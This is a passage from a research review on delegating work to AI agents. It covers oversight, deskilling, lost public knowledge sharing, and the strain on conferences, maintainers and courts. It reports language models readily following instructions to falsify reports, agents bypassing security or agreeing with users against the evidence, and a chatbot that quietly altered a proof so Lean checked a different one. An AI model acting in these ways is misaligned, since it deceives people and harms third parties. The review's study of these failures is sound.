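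The ratings are opinions, often about failures the person had never experienced, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People can't report failures they never noticed, so asking about their own experience doesn't solve the problem. Only 5 of 17 said they had experienced an agent bypassing security, while 15 of 17 said they had seen one agree with them against the evidence. Reddit users also post about unusual or annoying events, so the percentages don't show how often agents fail.

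Some participants changed what they checked. After an agent changed more than it should have, one began inspecting the full list of changes every time instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues want software to make such checks easier. It would show how the agent understands the task before work starts, and afterwards provide evidence of the agent's actions from a source other than the agent. They think people should oversee the terms of the delegation rather than most individual actions.

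Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, found similar preferences among users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026. People were generally content to set limits before the agent started or to review the result afterwards. One user let an agent handle outreach emails under a single rule, "nothing sends without a human." Users resented requests for approval while the agent was working, especially for steps they had already authorized. One user had to keep a browser open and authorize each step there because the approval window never appeared.

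Ma and colleagues distinguish gates, which are limits set in advance, from records that people read later and requests that someone has to answer during the work. People could keep gates and records without watching the agent all day, though a record comes too late for actions they can't undo. Users said the agent had given them what mattered to them in 29.4% of the posts that mainly described the effort of supervising, compared with 67.7% of posts about whether it had completed the task. People may be more likely to mention supervision when it annoys them, and a language model classified the posts, so these figures don't measure overall user satisfaction. But they suggest that a rule requiring approval of every step would be unpopular as well as ineffective.

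### Setting a goal and looking away

Supervision also depends on what the principal wants. Someone who asks only for a good result may prefer not to know how the agent gets it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. The researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups:

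- One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest.
- Another wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, and about 75% asked for honest reports.
- A third chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 50% chose the honest one.
- The last group set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy.

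A second study had 801 participants, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same. The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly. Participants didn't need to supervise the method, and leaving it unsupervised was easier on their conscience.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the study counted every setting except full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories. The stakes were only a few cents, so people might behave differently with a tax return or a company's accounts.

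Most people give today's agents written instructions instead of setting a dial. When participants wrote instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask for significantly more from machines than from human helpers. But language models were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. The models followed about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in a second game about declaring income for tax. People followed about 25% to 40% across the two games, even though they lost money by refusing.

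A human assistant who refuses to falsify a report is a check on the person giving the orders, and replacing that assistant with an agent may remove it. Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests most by adding an explicit ban on misreporting after the user's instructions, but such a ban has to name the specific kind of cheating. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all much older than today's models, so the exact compliance rates may no longer apply. The findings about how people set goals don't depend on these models.

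### Responsibility along a chain

In a hypothetical case, a traveler asks a travel company's agent for a refundable hotel room. The agent runs on a model from an outside developer and passes the booking to a sub-agent, which reserves a cheaper, non-refundable room. Each party can plausibly blame another. The traveler approved the booking but never saw the sub-agent. The travel company decided what its agent could do without asking for approval, and the developer trained the model. The sub-agent's operator may never have received the word "refundable".

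Tomašev and colleagues call this an accountability vacuum and doubt that a user can reasonably check every sub-agent. They propose that liability follow the contracts, so the traveler would claim against the travel company, which would claim against the sub-agent's operator. Each party would have to check the work it had passed on, and a permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. At certain points in the chain, called liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either stop and ask the person for new authority or accept full liability for everything that followed, which in practice a company would have to bear.

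This works less well when there is no company to claim against. People who run OpenClaw on their own computers are both its user and its deployer. They decide which files and accounts it can reach, so they may have nobody else to hold responsible for a bad setting.

Approval can also put blame on the wrong person. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which someone is blamed for a decision they had no real control over. If a tired user approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, the record will show that a person agreed. But the test of vigilance suggests most people would have done the same, so a company that relies on such approvals should share the responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues would ask for more human attention only when an action is important or uncertain, because constant requests teach people to approve without looking.

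What a company calls an agent may also affect who feels responsible for it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers. Of these, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The researchers then ran an experiment in which managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had.

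Calling an AI agent an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no significant difference across all managers. But where AI agents were already on the organization chart, managers who heard "AI employee" caught 16% fewer errors than those who heard "AI tool" (roughly 37% of the errors instead of 44%). They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. One manager said of mistakes by an "AI employee", "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

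BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), gives the drop as 18% and doesn't mention that it occurred only in this subgroup. The subgroup was also small. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* counts 813 reliable responses. If 23% came from organizations with AI on the chart, the subgroup had only about 60 responses for each label. These organizations were more often large and in technology or finance, so something other than the chart may explain why their managers reacted differently.

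The same managers were more likely to ask for another review, at about 72% compared with 50%. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes this as "kicking it down the road". Another review could still help, because if two people each caught 37% of the errors independently, they would catch about 60% between them, more than the 44% that one manager caught when reviewing the work of an AI tool. But the second reviewer may assume that the first has already looked carefully. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming one person responsible for each agent's work, and setting review standards that stop managers from replacing their own checking with a request for someone else's.

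## Whether people and communities learn less

A manager needs to know something about the work to catch an agent's mistakes, and people usually learn that by doing the work. If agents do it instead, a person may learn less, a community may share less of what its members know, and the total stock of general knowledge may shrink. None of these has to follow from the others. For example, programmers might stop posting their solutions in public even if they learn as much as ever. The stock of knowledge could also grow while people learn and share less, if AI adds enough new knowledge.

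Researchers know most about individual learning, because they can give some people an AI system, take it away and test everyone. Most of these experiments used chatbots rather than agents.

### Learning something new with a chatbot

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half the developers, chosen at random, got a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's own account of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical developer without the chatbot would outscore about 77% of those who had it. The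 chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between developers who used the chatbot and those who didn't was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without the chatbot had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them how to find errors. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this kind of learning, in which people pick up general knowledge while solving a specific problem.

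Scores within the AI group varied widely with how developers used the chatbot. Four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked how the code worked scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway.

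A chatbot may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 US adults and a chatbot based on GPT-5. The chatbot already had the solution to every problem, so a person could type "answer?" to get it. Partway through a session of 10 to 15 minutes, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

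| Task | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not those who had copied the chatbot's answers. In the second, they screened participants with a test before the practice problems instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

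In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

The AI group probably did worse because they had practiced less, or lost patience when the help was removed. Ten minutes of help can't make an adult forget how to add fractions. Participants also had little reason to persist, because nobody earned more for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect may have been gone by the next day.

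### When AI helps people learn

By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be chance (p = 0.068).

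Some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the later test.

As with the chatbots, the benefit depended on what students asked for. About 9% of the students who used AI asked it only to do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. They had lost that advantage when they wrote on their own a week later. Students who used AI only to help them understand or improve their own work kept most of their lead on the tests.

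Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steered people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes list six, and in four of them people learned more when steered away from ready-made answers. In one, high school students whose chatbot withheld answers later scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than students with an ordinary chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in this trial of about 1,000 students, access to the ordinary chatbot, which used GPT-4, raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

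Average gains across studies are modest. Contractor and Reyes calculate a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations from 14 other experiments. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 10 studies of programming students and finds a gain of 0.14, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of those studies let students use the AI during the test, so their results measure how well students perform with help rather than what they learned.

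The positive result also depends on how long people spend on the task. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students with AI used nearly all of it, spending less time writing and more time reading. Outside a laboratory, many people would use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as their classmates scored just as well.

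Incentives differed too. Contractor and Reyes's students knew that tests were coming and earned more for doing well, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had no such reason to learn. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that people learn when they expect to benefit. But these experiments compare people with and without AI, or different ways of using it. To estimate how sharply people cut their effort as agents improve, researchers would have to give different groups AI of different accuracy.

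Exams without AI might preserve the incentive to learn. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site with no enforced limit on AI, and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and screening out those who use it instead.

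### Understanding work that an agent did

Anthropic expects agents to harm skills more than the chatbot in the Trio experiment did, because a person can hand over the whole task without working out what to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

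The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot's users, but they knew less about the resulting program. When Balepur and colleagues showed them two pieces of code that did the same thing, the agent's users recognized their own 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while the chatbot's users did so 96% of the time. The agent's users correctly said what a part of their program was for 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot's users. Both groups were right about 75% of the time when predicting how a change to the code would affect the game.

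The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent had given its users a better program to build on, which made up for their weaker understanding of it.

The agent's programs were also longer, at about 125 lines of game logic compared with 83, so its users had more to remember. The chatbot was unusually restrictive, and no group worked entirely without AI. The knowledge the students missed was mostly specific to one program. Unlike the Trio experiment, this one doesn't show that students learned less about programming in general.

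Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. If this holds more widely, people who move from doing work to approving it will gradually know less about what they approve.

People may also miss more errors in AI-written work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. People found 11% more of the errors in the program they had written alone, and worked 20% faster on it.

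### People who already have the skill

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes failing to acquire a skill ("never-skilling") from losing one ("deskilling"). Most of the studies it covers last from a few minutes to a few weeks, which is too short to show whether experts lose skills they have practiced for years.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known longer study, in which Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. The AI their clinics introduced was an image recognition system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, not an agent or a chatbot. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations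 they did without AI.

The drop is worrying because missed growths can become cancer. But the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Critics, whose objections *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes, add that neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly. Both should have fallen if the doctors had become less skilled.

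A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but they showed no lasting improvement once the researchers accounted for differences between patients.

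These two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth after the AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds (margin of error 0.53 to 0.89). The figure for experienced doctors in Norway was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A moderate decline, to between 0.76 and 0.89 times the earlier odds, would fit both results. However, the studies counted different kinds of growth, and each had fewer than 20 doctors.

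AI seems to build skills in some jobs. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting tool, while junior ones did not. If that pattern is common, AI may help experts more than it helps them pass on their expertise to beginners.

### Fewer questions in public

When a programmer asks a chatbot for help, nobody else can read the answer. On the public forum Stack Overflow, the same exchange can help anyone who later has that problem. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) estimated that the release of ChatGPT reduced weekly posts there by 16%. The 2024 journal version estimated a 25% fall within six months of the release.

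To separate the effect of ChatGPT from other causes, the study compared Stack Overflow with sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. These included Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to it, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly posts fell from 100,000 to 70,000 on Stack Overflow and by 15% on the other sites. Without ChatGPT, posts on Stack Overflow would presumably also have fallen by 15%, to 85,000. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is then a loss of 15,000 posts, or about 18% of those 85,000.

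This method works only if all the sites would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT. If American software companies had cut jobs that winter and Chinese ones had not, some of the loss attributed to ChatGPT would really have come from the job cuts. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more for programming languages on which it had more training data. Job cuts alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Posts also received about as many votes as before, which suggests that the site lost useful questions as well as trivial ones.

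*Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues that also found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no change on Reddit, a general discussion site. Perhaps this is because people go to Reddit partly for conversation, which they are slower to replace with AI than answers. The paper also cites research on another knowledge-sharing site, where people took part less but asked more complex questions.

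*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Liang Lyu and co-authors, makes a similar comparison between Wikipedia articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject and articles that did not. Among newer, popular articles, those that resembled its output lost more readers and edits after ChatGPT was released. This comparison rules out causes that affect the whole site equally. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar are among the co-authors, so the test is not independent of the theory. Losing readers can make an article worse indirectly, because editors start as readers and an article that nobody edits goes out of date.

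All of this evidence concerns chatbots. Agents could reduce public sharing further, because a programmer whose agent finds and fixes a bug may never learn about the bug, and so never post a question about it. Agents could also increase sharing if developers designed them to publish what they find.

### More research on fewer topics

The stock of general knowledge also depends on professional researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools had more successful careers, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The paper's explanation is that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

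The papers span several eras of AI, so the result is mostly about tools that predate today's agents. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because scientists who already worked on data-rich subjects had more reason to adopt AI.

Scientists can produce more knowledge overall while studying fewer topics. Suppose 1,000 scientists each write one paper a year, spread evenly over 100 topics, or 10 papers per topic. With AI, each writes two papers a year, but together they cover only 95 topics, or about 21 papers per topic. Most people who rely on this research are better off, but a patient whose disease is among the five abandoned topics is worse off. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues treats general knowledge as a single number, so it can't represent this kind of loss.

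The fall in engagement may matter more than the narrower focus. Törnberg argues that science turns the work of fallible individuals into reliable knowledge through cooperation, criticism and correction. If scientists write more papers but respond less to one another's work, more mistakes may go uncorrected, and counting papers will overstate how much anyone knows.

### New knowledge from AI

AI has also begun to make discoveries. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. For any exponent above 1, even 1.001, it would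 be smaller than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. The disproof means that for some exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in which the number of such pairs is at least n raised to that exponent.

The basic model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that agents add nothing to general knowledge. The disproof is a clear exception, but it does little for fields such as medicine. General knowledge matters in the model because it helps people make decisions, and few people make decisions that depend on unit distances.

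It is also unclear whether a result that few people understand counts as shared knowledge. The answer depends on what people want to do with it. A mathematician who was trying to prove Erdős's conjecture only needs to trust that the disproof is correct in order to stop. People often rely on conclusions they couldn't derive, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing how chemists make it. For people who only need to rely on a result, it is shared as soon as it is public and trustworthy.

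When AI proves a theorem, people still have to understand the proof before they can use its method on another problem. The method becomes shared knowledge only as people study, explain and teach it, which takes human effort that finding the proof didn't. One leading computer science conference now requires a video of an author explaining each paper. If AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, the public record will grow faster than the knowledge people can build on.

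AI could do some of the explaining, and could use the method even if no person did. A computer can also confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether a result matters and whether an explanation of it is right. The nine mathematicians could check the disproof because they had spent years solving problems themselves. If AI discourages others from doing the same, fewer people will be able to check the next one.

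## Whether institutions can check what agents produce

Nine mathematicians could study the disproof of Erdős's conjecture closely because it was a single result. Conferences, software projects and courts have to deal with everything people submit, and agents make submitting work much easier. An institution's checking capacity, meaning how much submitted work it can examine properly in a given time, grows slowly because it depends mostly on trained people.

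The effort needed to produce work used to protect institutions in two ways. It limited how much work they received, because a researcher who needed a year to write a paper couldn't submit ten. It was also a sign of quality, since few people would spend a year on a result they didn't understand. Törnberg points out that professional norms also helped in science. Researchers reviewed other people's papers partly because others reviewed theirs, but agents have no such obligation.

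### How a backlog grows

An institution's backlog at the end of a week is the backlog at the start, plus what arrived, minus what the staff could check, with a minimum of zero. An office that can check 100 items a week has no lasting backlog if 95 arrive each week. If arrivals rise by 16%, to 110, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year, so a new item waits more than five weeks.

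Institutions with fixed deadlines can't let work pile up, so when they receive more of it, they have to spend less time on each item. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. It has promised decisions by February 1, 13 weeks after the submission deadline. If the same reviewers work the same hours, each paper will get about 48% as much time as before.

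The program committee, which chooses the papers, has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member has about 50 to read. With 800 papers, each would have about 24. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but other conferences need reviewers too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to two other theory conferences rose by 50% and 66% in a year. It also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

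### New rules at STOC

STOC's organizers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. They expect more mediocre papers because newcomers may not know the field's standards and so may submit weak work. They also worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. An increase in papers doesn't by itself prove that the extra ones are bad, since AI also helps good researchers finish more work.

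STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, limits each author to five submissions for 2027. Authors must give their names, make their papers public, and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Making the papers public lets reviewers put them into an AI system without breaking confidentiality, and discourages authors from submitting unfinished drafts.

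Making a video adds work for authors, but watching every video once would also take the committee about 700 hours, or seven hours per member. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, even if the mathematics is good. A proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it, so the video makes more sense as a test of whether someone should speak at a conference than of whether the result is true.

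These rules also affect people who aren't causing the problem. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, warns that the cap could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers, and that reviewers might judge non-native English speakers by their videos. It adds that AI could generate a video of an author explaining a paper, though this is too expensive for now.

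The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received slightly more than 1,600. The rules didn't bring the number back to what reviewers used to handle, but they may still have helped, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

### Hiring without counting papers

Researchers write many papers partly because employers count them. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow endorses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

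Unlike a cap on submissions, this proposal reduces the reward for writing a fourth paper. Candidates could still have AI write thirty papers and pick the best three, which is why the test of understanding matters. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch research funders already judge candidates on a few publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers. But asking for fewer papers only helps if someone reads them. When Fortnow ran a department, candidates submitted one paper each, and Fortnow isn't sure the committee always read it.

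Fortnow also doubts that committees can rely on other evidence. Once committees judge candidates by their statements about AI use, candidates will word those statements carefully or mislead. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, so a detailed letter is weaker evidence of how much the writer values the candidate.

### Security flaws found faster than people can fix them

Software maintainers face a similar problem with reports of security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger.

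*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing and marked as fixed by early November. Maintainers had received another 4,866 reports, according to Poireault's news report *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About two months earlier, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had counted 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. The recorded backlog therefore grew by 2,770 while the number of fixes grew by 15.

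At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the flaws already reported to them. This is implausibly slow, so the ledger probably misses many fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in late November, but about 88% of those flaws still had no confirmed patch.

Humans had not yet checked most of the possible flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 listed and confirmed 6,009. Comparing 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 findings, as VulnCheck does, therefore makes maintainers look slower than they are. Cornelißen adds in *Glasswing* (2026) that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their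 own software.

More accurate vulnerability reports from AI don't necessarily mean less work for open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says these reports have gone from mostly useless to high quality. A maintainer can quickly reject an obviously false report, but a correct one may take days, because someone has to write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. An agent could write the fix, but then the maintainer has to check the agent's code.

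Anthropic's new scanner is free, and projects have to sign up for it, so they can decide whether they have time for its reports. They can't do that when strangers send reports unasked. VulnCheck objects that the scanner leaves maintainers to work out which reports are valid. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may have described ordinary bugs. People had to read all 34 reports to find this out.

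### Courts and public consultations

Researchers can submit a rejected conference paper elsewhere, but a court has a duty to hear everyone with a valid claim, so it needs to know why it is getting more filings. Agents may be helping people who used to get no help, as Perlman hopes. They may also be making it cheap enough to file weak claims.

Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month, takes valid and invalid claims in no particular order, and always decides correctly. Now suppose agents increase filings by half.

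| | Before agents | Wider access | Mostly weak claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings per month | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Valid claims among them | 600 | 900 | 630 |
| Valid claims decided per month | 600 | 600 | 420 |
| Valid claims added to the backlog per month | 0 | 300 | 210 |

In both cases with agents, the backlog grows by 500 a month, so the court can't tell from the total number of filings which is happening. If agents widen access, the court still upholds only 600 claims a month, and it needs more judges or a simpler procedure to benefit the new claimants. If agents mostly add weak claims, 180 fewer people a month get what they are owed, and filtering out those claims early would help much more.

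The success rate of court filings can be misleading because it can fall while the number of valid claims rises. Suppose that after people start using AI agents, monthly filings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and valid ones rise from 600 to 750. The success rate would fall from 60% to 50%. To measure the effect of agents, a court would have to compare the number of valid claims before and after their use, and record whether each person had a lawyer or used AI. It would also need to judge the writing separately from the claim, because a tenant whose agent invents a legal precedent may still be owed their deposit.

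In a public consultation, a regulator doesn't have to decide a case for each person who writes. It can group 10,000 letters that make the same argument and answer them together, and AI can help with the grouping. The number of letters matters more if the regulator treats it as a measure of public support, and people can fabricate that support.

### Ways to reduce the number of submissions

Charging a fee, like the deposit on refund claims described earlier, takes little staff time but is hardest on people with little money. A $50 fee wouldn't stop a company from filing 1,000 complaints worth $200 each, but it might stop a tenant with one good claim. An institution could exempt people on low incomes, but its staff would then have to check incomes.

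Quotas treat rich and poor more equally, but they limit each person rather than the total number of submissions. With a cap of five, 333 authors working alone could produce all 1,665 STOC submissions. ICLR limits authors who have never published at a major AI conference to one paper, while others may submit 20. This makes it harder to flood the conference through new authors, but it also prevents newcomers from submitting a second good paper.

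The identity checks that make a quota enforceable are often slowest for authors without an institution. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) tells these authors that verifying their profiles on the submission site may take a couple of weeks. It doesn't present verification as a measure against AI, but a conference that used such checks to enforce a quota would impose the same delay. Identity checks also don't show whether a paper is any good.

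Tests of understanding bring back some of the effort that AI removed, but they take expert time. They suit a job interview with five candidates better than a conference with 1,665 papers. They would be unfair in court, because people shouldn't have to understand the law to benefit from it.

### Using AI to check more

AI can also increase checking capacity. If AI let STOC's reviewers work twice as fast and just as carefully, they could handle almost all of the extra papers. The computer scientist Uriel Feige argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI can make reviews both faster and better, and that conferences should rethink their role as a result.

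Conferences disagree about how much reviewers may use AI. STOC lets them use it to check correctness and earlier work, but expects them to evaluate the paper themselves. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with a language model, and may reject papers submitted by those who do. This rule keeps judgment with people, but it gives up some of the reviewing capacity AI could add, and enforcing it takes work.

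AI can also help before a paper is submitted. STOC 2026 offered authors automated feedback before the deadline, so they could fix mistakes before review. This only helps with errors the AI can recognize, and a model that helped write the paper may miss the same error again when checking it.

Törnberg's proposed review credits would make reviewing capacity grow with submissions, but participants might write superficial reviews to earn credits or agree to praise one another's work. Törnberg therefore suggests reviewing the reviews, which would use some of the added capacity.

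### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a more reliable remedy. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. An expert then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or follow the whole argument, to know that the conclusion is true.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete proof of about 43 million lines in 24 days, or about 625 pages of the original per day. The proof assistant Lean checked the new proof.

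The work also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were more noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they avoided a flaw in one published argument by taking a different route. In this case, automated checking was very fast and more thorough than the human review it supplemented.

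People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches what they mean. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, thinks Lean has a good record but warns that it may verify the wrong theorem. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

A successful check also doesn't show that the version written for people is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one the chatbot was given.

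Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One step in the paper has a stronger bound than the closest result in the Lean version. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound elsewhere can't rely on the Lean check for it. They also prove that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, though this doesn't mean most translations go wrong.

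### Importance and fairness

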